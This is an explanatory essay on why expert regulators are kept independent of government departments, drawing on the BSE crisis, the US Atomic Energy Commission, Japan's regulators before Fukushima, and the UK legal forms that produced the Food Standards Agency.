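# Independence of expert regulators from the government departments they advise

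## What it means for a regulator to be at arm's length

An arm's-length body is a public body that ministers fund and answer for to some degree but do not direct day to day. Governments give such bodies work that requires specialist judgement, such as licensing medicines, inspecting nuclear reactors or setting limits on chemicals in food. Some people now propose the same arrangement for testing AI systems. The UK has around 90 regulators of various kinds, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024), including the Food Standards Agency, which oversees food safety in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Stuart Hudson, a former official at the UK's energy and competition regulators, told the committee that putting decisions beyond direct political control is unusual in a democracy. The arrangement therefore needs a justification, and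 some people dispute the usual ones.

A minister is a politician who runs a government department and answers to parliament for it. Officials are the department's permanent staff. Where the department sponsors an expert body, they pass on its money, monitor its performance and usually propose its board members. The expert body employs the scientists, engineers and inspectors who judge whether something is safe. The regulated industry has to abide by their judgement, and generally knows more about its own products than anyone else does. Parliament writes the law under which the body works and can call in its leaders for questioning. The system exists to benefit the public, which mostly takes no notice until something goes wrong. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries about these relationships. The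 OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) describes contact between the parties as inevitable and desirable, but it is hard to tell proper influence from improper influence.

### Advising and regulating

Some expert bodies only advise a minister on what the evidence supports, and the minister decides. A regulator in the strict sense has its own legal powers. The OECD defines it as a body authorised by statute to impose obligations through means such as licences, inspections and enforcement. Germany has both kinds of body in merger control. The Federal Cartel Office can forbid a merger, while the Monopoly Commission can only give an opinion on it.

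The UK government's guidance page *Public bodies* distinguishes bodies that advise ministers from bodies with executive or regulatory functions, but many bodies do both. The Food Standards Agency, for example, advises ministers on food law and also enforces parts of it. The difference matters because the two jobs need different protections. An adviser needs the freedom to reach a conclusion and state it publicly, and a minister can reject the advice without reducing that freedom. A regulator also needs its decisions to stand. A body with both jobs can therefore be well protected in its enforcement work but easy to silence as an adviser.

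### Formal, actual and perceived independence

Formal independence is the protection from ministers that law and founding documents give a regulator. Actual independence is how far the regulator decides in practice without direction from ministers or industry. Perceived independence is how far the public, or another audience, believes it decides freely. A regulator can have one kind of independence without the others, though people often talk as if the three always occur together.

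The National Rivers Authority, which policed water pollution in England and Wales in the early 1990s, was legally separate from the Department of the Environment. Its first Director General nevertheless resigned, allegedly because a minister in that department had pressed for leniency towards a textile firm near the minister's own constituency. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone recounts the case in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998) as a warning against assuming that a legally separate regulator is independent in practice.

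A regulator with little legal protection may still go for years without a minister interfering. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, point out that statutes in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers that nobody expects them to use except in an emergency. Two OECD staff members, Faisal Naru and William Below, go further in *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), arguing that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one in a separate body. They name no case and don't claim that this is common.

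A regulator can appear independent without being so. If a minister picks a committee of eminent professors for their known views, and the minister's staff rewrite its reports before publication, the public may still trust it completely as long as nobody finds out. People may also distrust a regulator that does act independently. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee reported a "worrying perception" that political loyalty explained some appointments and reappointments of regulatory leaders better than suitability did. People may doubt a chair under that suspicion even if the chair decides every case on its merits.

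Formal protection seems to help. Among 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, Hanretty and Koop found that those with more formal protection tended to be more independent in practice, though the effect was modest and the strength of the country's rule of law mattered much more.

### Independent of whom?

A regulator may resist pressure from ministers and still give in to pressure from others. Ministers are the obvious threat, since they can issue guidance, squeeze budgets and decline to reappoint people. In 2000 the British government chose not to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition authority. Some observers told the *Financial Times* that the real reason was his refusal to open politically inspired inquiries into sectors where he saw no evidence of anti-competitive practices. Others thought he was not up to the job. Such disputes are usually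 hard to settle because the government rarely has to give its reasons.

Officials influence regulators less visibly than ministers do. Majone's remarks on European Commissioners suggest how this works. The Treaty of Rome required Commissioners to be completely independent, but many were politicians who expected to resume a career at home, which made national pressure hard to withstand. A civil servant on loan to a regulator, whose next promotion depends on the sponsoring department, is in much the same position, even if no minister intervenes.

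A regulator also needs distance from the industry it regulates. Capture is a regulator's drift towards serving that industry, and it can happen without bribery. A regulator depends on firms for information and talks to them every week, but has no such regular contact with the public. The OECD adds that consumer lobbies can capture a regulator too.

These pressures interact, so calling a regulator "independent" is uninformative unless we say whom it is independent of. One hypothesis in the academic literature is that a regulator close to its industry gains an ally against politicians and so becomes more independent of them. Hanretty and Koop tested a version of this and found no clear support. Pressures can also combine, as when a firm lobbies a minister who then presses the regulator, which allegedly happened with the textile firm. Some regulators told the OECD that they had responded to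 such pressure by going public.

### Why governments give the power away

The simplest reason for keeping a regulator at arm's length is to remove a conflict of duties. If a department must both help an industry prosper and protect the public from it, those duties will sometimes conflict, and one minister will decide between them, often in private. The UK's agriculture ministry was in this position during the epidemic of BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people. Moving responsibility for safety elsewhere gives each side its own office, which makes disagreements harder to hide, though the tension between trade and safety remains. The same reasoning applies where the state owns one of the firms in a market and also writes the rules for all of them.

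Another reason for keeping a regulator at arm's length is that a minister may give too little weight to harm that falls after the next election. Suppose scientists find that a widely sold product is hazardous. A public warning would cost the sector £100 million before the election and avoid £300 million of harm after it, leaving the country £200 million better off. If the minister counts each pound lost before the election in full and each pound of harm after it at a fraction *w*, the warning looks worthwhile to the minister only if 300*w* is more than 100, so *w* must be above one third. A minister who expects to be out of office by then, or expects voters to have forgotten, could easily have a lower *w*. Majone makes the general point that elected politicians have few incentives to pursue policies whose success, if it comes, will come after the next election. An official who never faces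 the voters ought to have a *w* much closer to 1.

*Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, showed that a government can go wrong by choosing the best policy at every moment, even if it cares fully about the future and makes no mistakes. Its example is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. People would stay away if they believed the government would never pay for flood defences there. But they know that once the houses are up, it will be sensible for the government to build dams and levees, so they build and the government pays for the defences.

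In the two-period version of the argument, people make a choice $x_1$ now, partly by guessing the policy $\pi_2$ that the government will pick later. By the time the government picks it, $x_1$ has already happened, and a government doing its best from there ignores the influence that $\pi_2$ had on $x_1$ through people's expectations. With $S$ for social welfare and $x_2$ for people's later choice, the term that drops out of the calculation is

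$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

The case for a government binding itself in advance depends on how far the expected policy shifts people's early choices, multiplied by how much those choices matter. If either factor is zero, doing what is best at each moment is harmless. Otherwise the government does better by committing beforehand.

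The invented warning matches the flood plain case if the harm falls on the public and is £80 million instead of £300 million, and if firms can remove the hazard at the outset for £20 million. Once the product is on sale, a warning would cost firms £100 million and save the public only £80 million, so even a perfectly far-sighted minister who weighs costs and benefits will not issue one. Firms foresee this and don't spend the £20 million, so the public bears the £80 million of harm. Had firms been certain of a warning, they would have spent the £20 million to avoid losing £100 million, and no warning would have been needed. A promise to warn is therefore worth having, even though a reasonable minister would break it once the product was on sale.

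Majone carried this argument over to regulators. No parliament can bind the next one, so a government's promises about future policy are always open to doubt, and handing the decisions to someone else makes them easier to believe. He was thinking largely of utilities. Once a water company has paid for its pipes, politicians are tempted to hold prices below cost, and a company that expects this won't lay the pipes. Some historians say this is why nearly thirty American states set up commissions between 1907 and 1922 to take over utility regulation from city governments.

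Delegating decisions to a regulator makes a government's policy commitments credible only under certain conditions. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, names two: the delegate must not be prone to the same changes of heart as the politician, and the politician must have no opportunity to influence the delegate's decisions. This runs against the ordinary instinct to delegate to people who share one's aims. For example, a regulator whose chief needs the minister's approval for a second term will soon adopt much the same priorities as the minister. Even a commitment that meets both conditions is not absolute, since a parliamentary majority can repeal the law that created the regulator. Hanretty and Koop note that studies of whether independence leads to better policy, most of them about central banks, have been inconclusive. The theory mainly concerns inflation and investment, and applying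 it to food or reactor safety takes an extra, though natural, step.

The remaining reason for separation is expertise. A separate body can protect experts' judgement by appointing them on merit and leaving them free to report an unwelcome finding without first clearing it with someone whose career it may damage. Ministers don't need such a body just to have experts. As Majone observes, politicians write extremely detailed tax law, and departments routinely hire consultants or keep their own analysts. Governments also have less creditable motives for delegating a decision, such as trying to shift the blame for it.

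### The democratic objection

Voters can remove a minister, but a witness told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that "they can't vote out bad regulators". In 1955 the American political scientist Marver Bernstein made a similar complaint. He attacked the independent commissions of the United States as a danger to democracy, and described the thinking behind them as "the substitution of the voice of the expert for the voice of the people". The objection has force because regulators' decisions are seldom purely technical. A strict pollution limit may close a factory, for example, and whether cleaner water is worth the lost jobs is not a scientific question. Majone, who favours independent regulators, concedes that elected politicians can hand over their powers but not their legitimacy.

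Majone argues that a regulator can make its own judgements and still answer for them. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, describes itself in a similar way, saying that ministers fund it and hold it to account but have no part in its decisions about whom to inspect, investigate or prosecute. In Majone's view, the simplest way to make a regulator answer for its decisions is to require it to give reasons. Once it has to publish those reasons, courts can review them, other experts can criticise them, and a parliamentary committee can question the regulator about them.

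Elected politicians can also keep the power to overrule a regulator, provided that they use it openly. When the German Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies may appeal to the Minister of Economics, who can allow it for the sake of the wider economy. But the minister must first obtain the Monopoly Commission's opinion, and the process is public. Ministers have rarely overruled the office. Majone's general rule is that overriding a regulator should be hard enough to keep it independent, but not so hard that critics can fairly call it undemocratic. He considered the European Central Bank close to impossible to override, since changing its status generally takes a treaty amendment that every member state accepts.

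These mechanisms answer the objection only where they exist and somebody uses them. In Britain in 1998, Majone found little structured supervision of regulators by Parliament and weak court protection for people affected by regulators' decisions. In 2024 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee still judged parliamentary scrutiny of regulators to be reactive and piecemeal, and proposed a new statutory body, an Office for Regulatory Performance, to help Parliament scrutinise them properly.

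## Finding the conflict that independence is meant to remove

Almost every department has duties that pull against each other, and most of these tensions need no new regulator. A transport ministry wants journeys to be both quick and safe, for example, and can argue about the balance in public. The trouble starts when one answer to a scientific question would damage something else the department is responsible for, and the department can also influence what the answer is or who hears it. An organisation chart shows which duties sit together, but not who has a hold over the evidence. Three questions help with that:

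- Who gains from a reassuring answer?
- Who edits the advice?
- Who controls its release?

Asking whose work in the department would get harder after an unwelcome result shows who gains from reassurance. If those people also edit the advice or decide when to publish it, the department has a conflict of interest, even if nobody has yet behaved badly. Britain's agriculture ministry, the US Atomic Energy Commission and Japan's industry ministry each promoted an industry while judging its safety, and each country eventually separated the two jobs.

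### BSE and the Ministry of Agriculture

When bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, appeared in Britain in the mid-1980s, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) was responsible for the prosperity of farming, including beef exports, as well as for animal health and much of food safety. The Department of Health was responsible for human health, but it learned about sick cattle largely from MAFF's vets.

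In November 1986 pathologists at MAFF's Central Veterinary Laboratory recognised that they had probably found a new disease. The cows' brains had microscopic holes, as in scrapie, a sheep disease that had long been known. The following month the laboratory's head of pathology, Raymond Bradley, warned colleagues in a memo that "bovine scrapie" would have severe repercussions for exports and possibly for people. He marked the memo confidential for those reasons. During the first half of 1987 senior vets restricted what staff could tell outsiders. Ministers heard about the disease in June 1987, and a veterinary journal published the first scientific description that October.

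By the end of the year MAFF's epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, had worked out how the disease was spreading. Cattle were eating meat and bone meal, a protein supplement that renderers made from animal carcasses, including those of cattle. Yet MAFF did not consult the Chief Medical Officer, the government's most senior doctor, until March 1988, about sixteen months after its own laboratory had recognised the disease. All this time farmers could legally send visibly sick cows to slaughter for food. MAFF officials had recommended in February that the government destroy such animals and compensate their owners, but the minister, John MacGregor, was reluctant. A small working party of outside scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, considered the question and advised in June that the animals should be destroyed. The government banned the feed in July and began the slaughter in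 August.

Southwood's report, published in February 1989, said BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. For years, ministers and officials quoted the reassurance and mostly left out the warning. In November 1989 the government went further than Southwood had recommended and banned cattle brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food, but it played down the ban's importance for public health.

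In May 1990 vets diagnosed a disease similar to BSE in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie did not. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and the Chief Medical Officer, Donald Acheson, said that everyone could eat beef safely. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reports the later public inquiry's view that, by September 1994, new knowledge had significantly changed the scientific assessment of whether people could catch BSE. At least some of those making public statements knew that it was possible. In 1995 inspectors found spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouse staff had passed as fit to eat. That December the Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, still said on television that there was "no conceivable risk".

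On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told the House of Commons about ten unusually young patients with a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal human brain disease. The government's advisory committee had concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

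### What the Phillips Inquiry found

The new Labour government announced the BSE Inquiry in December 1997 and set it up on 12 January 1998 under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. Its sixteen-volume report, published in October 2000, is less damning than most retellings of the story. The inquiry found that the government had not lied about BSE, that ministers and officials had sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, and that MAFF did not have a policy of favouring farmers at the expense of consumers. It considered the feed ban and the offal ban sensible, though not always timely or well enforced, and thought that most of the people who had dealt with BSE before March 1996 deserved credit.

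The BSE Inquiry was much more critical of how the government acted on its belief that the risk to humans was remote. Ministers were so anxious to prevent an alarmist reaction that they ran what amounted to a campaign of reassurance, and the public felt betrayed when the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to people. The early secrecy also slowed the count of cases just when MAFF needed to know how far the disease had spread, because under the restrictions of 1987 private vets had not been given a description of the disease and could hardly report it.

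Telling people that beef was safe also weakened the precautions. The slaughtermen who had to cut out spinal cords and the inspectors who checked their work had all heard the same message, and the inquiry concluded that this belief affected how rigorously people carried out the measures to protect human health. Suspect protein also got into cattle feed despite the feed ban, because mills made cattle feed on the same equipment as pig and poultry feed, which could still contain the protein. Officials assumed that traces would not matter, but an experiment later showed that one gram of infected brain was enough to infect a cow. More than 40,000 of the British cattle that developed BSE were born after the ban.

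The inquiry's account describes problems with expert committees, which people often propose as the cure. MAFF's officials knew enough in February 1988 to want sick cows kept out of food, but waiting for Southwood's advice delayed action by several months. The trade news site Just Food reported the inquiry's finding that the slow process of appointing committees held up effective action. After Southwood's report came out, people treated a provisional opinion as settled science. Ministers later asked their standing committee on BSE both how large the risk was and what to do about it, which made it hard to separate the science from the policy.

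MAFF had a conflict of interest because a beef scare would hurt exports and farm incomes, and MAFF would have to find money for compensation. It also controlled the release of information about BSE in the months that mattered most, since almost everyone who understood the disease worked for it until 1988.

It is harder to say who edited the advice. The inquiry did not accuse MAFF of rewriting Southwood's conclusions. But Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, in *BSE: Risk, Science, and Governance* (2005), report that Southwood later admitted his group had considered a wider ban on cattle brain in food and dropped the idea because they thought MAFF would not accept it. If so, MAFF influenced the advice without any official having to edit it. An investigator who only compares drafts will miss this kind of influence, and should also ask the advisers what they decided not to recommend.

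MAFF also had influence over the research as its main funder. The government spent more than £60 million on research into BSE, CJD and related diseases between 1987 and 1996, and Times Higher Education puts MAFF's share at £37.9 million, or a little over 60 per cent. With hindsight, the inquiry thought that some of the research could have started earlier, and that the government might have benefited from recruiting experts from the wider scientific community.

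### The US Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal body with five commissioners, already ran America's nuclear weapons programme when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it two more jobs. It had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and protect the public from the dangers of those stations. Combining these jobs made more sense then than it seems to now, because hardly anyone outside the AEC knew much about reactors and there was not yet an industry to regulate.

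In 1957 the AEC published a study estimating that the worst accident its scientists could imagine at a power station would kill up to 3,400 people. By 1964 companies wanted to build much larger reactors, so the AEC had the study updated, and the new estimates reached 45,000 deaths. The AEC's staff thought such an accident extremely unlikely but had no good way to calculate its probability. The commission decided not to publish the update and released the papers only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under freedom of information law.

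The AEC officials who promoted nuclear power also controlled much of the safety research. Milton Shaw's division was developing the commission's favourite project, the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. It also funded research into the safety of ordinary reactors. In a 1972 series for *Science*, Robert Gillette described researchers at the national laboratories who had lost safety funding to the breeder and felt unable to speak freely to the AEC's regulatory staff.

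One of their worries was emergency cooling, which is supposed to flood a reactor's core with water if a large pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the water escaped through the break before it could cool the simulated core. The AEC issued interim rules and then held public hearings, which began in January 1972 and lasted well over a year. Several laboratory scientists testified that they did not share the commission's confidence. The tests showed that the AEC had less evidence for its assurances than it had implied, though they did not show that the real systems would fail, because the apparatus was a crude model of a real reactor.

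The conflict occasionally appeared in writing. In September 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser at the AEC, suggested that the agency stop approving a compact type of containment building that used a pool of water to condense escaping steam. Joseph Hendrie, one of the agency's senior regulators, found the idea attractive in some ways but replied that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". A regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power might also have hesitated, because so many plants already used the design, but saving the industry would not have been part of its job.

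Judged by the three questions, the AEC had a purer form of conflict than MAFF did. In 1961 it had put its regulatory staff under separate management, but both sides still answered to the same five commissioners. Those commissioners gained from good news about reactors and decided what to publish, while Shaw, a division head with a reactor to build, controlled the safety research. In 1973 a new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took that research away from Shaw, who then resigned.

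Congress went further in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, and a different agency took over weapons and reactor development. The Act gave the NRC its own research office so that it would not have to rely on the promoters of nuclear power for evidence. Concern about the conflict was one motive for the change. Another was that President Nixon wanted nuclear plants sooner after the 1973 oil embargo, and he hoped that an agency that only regulated would license them faster.

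### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan made the opposite choice as late as 2001, when it created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). NISA came under the same branch of METI that promoted nuclear power. Its officials rotated through the rest of the ministry, so few stayed long enough to become specialists. An official who upset the power companies might also soon need their cooperation in another post. A Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office, outside METI, was supposed to check NISA's work.

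Signs of trouble appeared long before the accident. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric told the government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had hidden damage at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Regulators passed the engineer's name to TEPCO, and the public heard nothing about it until 2002. Power companies later disclosed that officials at NISA, whose job was to inspect safety, had asked them to bring supporters to public meetings about nuclear fuel.

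On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission to investigate the accident, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described the regulators as captured by the companies they were supposed to control.

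The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami above the plant's ground level could knock out all electrical power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for such a tsunami, but did not order it to. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission had considered whether plants should be able to survive a long power failure, and had asked the power companies to draft the explanation of why this was unnecessary. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission thought they might have prevented the accident.

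METI had a great deal to lose from an alarming answer, because its 2010 energy plan relied on nuclear power for about half of Japan's electricity by 2030. But the companies partly controlled the editing, as the episode of the power failures shows. TEPCO also had some control over release. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, against the 5.7 metres it had planned for. TEPCO gave NISA that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the wave arrived. Someone who asked the three questions only about the ministry would have missed the companies' influence, so it is worth asking them about the regulated firms as well.

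In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It is administratively part of the Ministry of the Environment, but by law its chair and four commissioners exercise their powers independently. The prime minister appoints them for five-year terms with the consent of the Diet. A "no return" rule, with some exceptions in the first five years, stops the authority's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new law also lets the authority apply new safety standards to old reactors, a power that NISA lacked. In November 2024 it refused a restart under the new standards for the first time, because the operator of a reactor at Tsuruga could not rule out an active fault underneath it.

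### Would a separate body have done better?

Three failures at agencies with a conflict do not prove that the conflict caused them. Inquiries follow disasters, so an agency that did both jobs adequately seldom becomes a case study. French nuclear inspectors worked wholly or partly under the industry ministry for decades, until a 2006 law made them a separate authority. France had no accident on the scale of Fukushima during that time. This is weak evidence, since severe accidents are rare under any arrangement, but a fair test would have to include such cases.

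A separate body would probably have made the central scientific mistake about BSE too. Government scientists assumed early on that cattle had caught scrapie from the remains of sheep in their feed. The Independent's *Inquiry rejects outright belief that disease is 'sheep scrapie in cattle'* reports Lord Phillips's explanation that this was comforting because people do not catch scrapie. The inquiry concluded that BSE was a new and more potent disease, although its origin is still uncertain and a government review in 2001 did not rule scrapie out. The Independent describes the scrapie theory as the view of the scientific establishment, which was much larger than MAFF. An independent food agency in 1989 would have consulted many of the same scientists and very likely received the same answer. The Department of Health was not responsible for farmers' interests, yet two successive Chief Medical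 Officers also told the public that beef was safe.

An agency with no responsibility for beef exports would have had much less reason to keep quiet, however. It could have told vets and the Department of Health about the disease in early 1987, and could have repeated Southwood's warning along with his reassurance. Earlier openness might have brought the feed ban forward by some months. Because cows show no signs of BSE for around five years, infections were multiplying unseen, and even a few months could have spared many animals. Nobody can say how many human infections an earlier ban would have prevented. The case for the Food Standards Agency, which took over food safety from MAFF in 2000, is therefore stronger on candour than on scientific foresight.

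A separate body might also have had different evidence, because evidence depends on who pays for research and which questions they ask, and MAFF paid for most of it. With its own budget, a separate body might have tested the scrapie theory sooner, or commissioned the one-gram experiment before the feed ban rather than years after it. This is speculation, but it suggests that moving experts out of a ministry achieves little if the ministry keeps the laboratories.

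The American case is something closer to a before-and-after comparison, and it reflects poorly on the reform. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and operators there had made the same mistake, but no effective warning reached Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC's regulation. Much of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and its chair at the time of the accident was Joseph Hendrie. The NRC also kept licensing plants with the type of containment that Hanauer had wanted to stop, which was also used in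 the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima.

In Japan, the Nuclear Safety Commission sat outside METI but still deferred to the power companies. In 2007, reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency had also judged that NISA was effectively independent of METI's promotional branch. In his preface to the English version of the Diet commission's report, Kurokawa puts much of the blame on deference and group loyalty, and suggests that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have acted the same way. If he is right, changing the structure would have done little by itself. Yet the Nuclear Regulation Authority has been a much tougher regulator than NISA, even though most of its first staff came from NISA. It also started with stronger legal powers, and the public had just watched three reactors melt down, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from leaving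 METI.

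## Choosing a legal form

A British government that takes safety judgements away from a ministry can give them to one of five main kinds of organisation. These differ in how closely a minister can direct the work, who employs the staff, who sets the budget and who answers in Parliament when something goes wrong. No single law defines them. According to the National Audit Office's *Central oversight of arm's-length bodies* (2021), the Cabinet Office, which oversees public bodies, classifies them differently from the national statistics office.

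### The five forms

The simplest choice is a unit inside a department. A minister can create one without legislation, change its priorities quickly and close it. The prime minister can also move it to another department, as happened to the AI Security Institute in the July 2026 reorganisation (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*).

An advisory committee, such as Richard Southwood's working party on BSE, brings in outside experts, who usually serve part-time. The members can reach their own conclusions, but the minister chooses them and usually sets their questions, and the department's officials organise their meetings and papers. If the minister ignores the advice, the committee can do little about it.

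An executive agency is legally part of a department but has its own chief executive, who runs it from day to day. The agriculture ministry, MAFF, set up the Meat Hygiene Service as an executive agency in 1995 to inspect slaughterhouses. This form suits work that needs good management more than independence from ministers.

A non-departmental public body has its own board and sits outside any department, though one department sponsors it. The two sign a framework agreement that sets out the body's role and its lines of accountability. The Environment Agency, for example, is a non-departmental public body and employs its own staff, who are not civil servants.

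A non-ministerial department is a government department with no minister at its head. According to the government's guidance page *Public bodies*, such a department is staffed by civil servants and usually has its own accounts and its own estimate, which is a request to Parliament for money. The Food Standards Agency and HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, are both non-ministerial departments.

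| Form | Who directs it | Who employs its staff | Who sets its budget | Who answers in Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a department | The minister, through senior officials | The department | The department | The minister |
| Advisory committee | Its members decide what to advise; the minister usually sets the questions | The department employs the support staff; members are outsiders | The department | The minister |
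| Executive agency | A chief executive, within policy and targets that the minister sets | The department | The department | The minister, with the chief executive answering for how the agency is run |
| Non-departmental public body | Its own board, within a framework agreed with the sponsoring department | Usually the body itself | Mostly the sponsoring department | The sponsoring minister; the body's leaders give evidence to committees |
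| Non-ministerial department | Its board or office-holder, within its statute | The body itself, as part of the civil service | The Treasury and Parliament, usually through its own estimate | A minister from another department; its chief official answers for the money |

The order in the table is approximate. A non-ministerial department has no minister in charge, but it belongs to central government, and its staff share a career structure with the officials they may have to contradict. A non-departmental body is more separate from central government in these respects but less so in others. For example, the National Audit Office points out that the most senior official in the sponsoring department remains ultimately accountable to Parliament for the body's performance, so the department always has a reason to supervise it.

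Whether a body is established in statute can matter more than its label, because it affects how quickly ministers can abolish it. In August 2020 the health secretary announced the abolition of Public Health England, an executive agency, and it had closed by October 2021 without an Act of Parliament. In August 2010 ministers announced the abolition of the Audit Commission, a statutory body that oversaw local council audits. They needed an Act to abolish it, and it did not close until March 2015.

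### When a function may sit at arm's length

The Cabinet Office, the Treasury and the sponsoring department all have a say in which form a new body takes. The Cabinet Office's *Public bodies reform* (2022) sets three tests, of which an existing body must meet at least one to stay at arm's length:

- its work is technical;
- its work has to be politically impartial;
- it has to be free to establish facts for itself.

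A department that wants a new body must also show that it meets at least one of these tests, as a minister confirmed in a written answer of February 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Arms Length Bodies* (2025). Government policy is to create arm's-length bodies only as a last resort, and the department also needs formal approval from Cabinet Office ministers and from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending. This process did not change between July 2024 and March 2026, according to another written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Arms Length Bodies* (2026).

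The tests are easy to pass. Almost any specialised work is technical, and a food safety body could claim to meet all three. MAFF's own veterinary laboratory could have met at least two of them in 1986, but applying them would not have revealed that its parent ministry had a conflict of interest. The tests also do not settle which form a body should take or what protection it should have.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, believes the tests, unchanged since 2010, are poorly suited to the modern state, as Owen (2023) reports in *Rules over public bodies should be re-written, IFG says*. It argues that the "last resort" rule has pushed ministers into worse choices, such as outsourcing the probation service and abolishing the Audit Commission. It wants new tests that would let ministers use public bodies more flexibly.

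The Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, worries about the opposite problem. In *Consider merging small govt bodies to achieve better value for taxpayer money* (April 2026), it observed that governments had been trying to reduce the number of public bodies since 2009 while still setting up new ones. It could not tell how seriously departments had considered the alternatives. If the committee is right, the rule may damage the reputation of public bodies without doing much to limit their number.

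### How the Food Standards Agency became a department

In March 1997, the Labour Party asked Philip James, a nutrition scientist, to design a food agency. He finished his report on 30 April, the day before the general election, and the new prime minister, Tony Blair, published it on 8 May. The report's summary, reproduced in the University of Reading's *Proposed UK Food Standards Agency*, recommends a non-departmental public body with executive powers.

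James modelled his proposal on the arrangements for workplace safety, which he thought had earned public trust. There, a commission that included nominees of employers and unions set policy, and a separate executive enforced the law. His food commission would have about ten members, with public and consumer interests in the majority. It would report to Parliament through health ministers. He also suggested that the agency report to a council of ministers that included the agriculture minister.

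Blair's government gave the job of preparing the legislation to the agriculture minister, in consultation with the health secretary, as Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, shows. MAFF was therefore responsible for designing the body that would replace it. The government's plan appeared in January 1998 as a white paper, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food's *The Food Standards Agency* (1998). It kept much of James's design but made several changes:

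- Commissioners would sit as individuals. So many groups had an interest in food that no board of workable size could represent them all.
- The commission and its staff would form one legal body. The law stopped the workplace safety commission from intervening in particular enforcement cases, partly because its members represented interested groups. Food commissioners would not, so the government wanted them to be responsible for everything the agency did.
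- There would be no special council of ministers, because ordinary cabinet committees could do the same job.
- The staff would be civil servants, including the chief executive, whom James had wanted to keep outside the usual civil service career path.

In 1998 the government still described the planned Food Standards Agency as a public body like the one for workplace safety. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food's *The Food Standards Agency* (1999), which contained a draft bill, proposed a non-ministerial department instead.

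The most likely reason for the change is the work that ministers wanted the agency to do. The white paper had argued that advising ministers, preparing legislation and representing Britain in European negotiations was work that many departments did, and that it needed people with civil service training. It also called for staff to move between the agency and other departments, so that the agency's attitudes would spread. The notes to the draft bill added that most of the government's expertise on food safety would now be in the agency and would not be duplicated elsewhere. According to Hansard (1999), when the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, introduced the bill in June 1999, he called the agency "the principal authority in Government" on food safety and said that it would negotiate in the European Union on ministers' behalf. Negotiating for ministers would have been awkward for an organisation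 outside government.

This explanation is partly inference, because the white paper gave those reasons for employing civil servants, not for changing the agency's legal form. The work did not strictly require a department, since the Health and Safety Executive employed civil servants and was still a non-departmental body. People have since forgotten the distinction, even at the agency, whose chair, Heather Hancock, told peers in the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Food safety risk management post Brexit* (2018) that James had recommended a government department.

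The *Food Standards Act 1999* became law that November, and the Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. The Act provided for a chair, a deputy chair and eight to twelve other members. Ministers in London and the authorities in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland shared the appointments. Scotland has since set up its own body, Food Standards Scotland. By 2024 the Food Standards Agency had more than 1,500 staff and a budget of about £140 million, according to its publication *The FSA Brochure* (2024).

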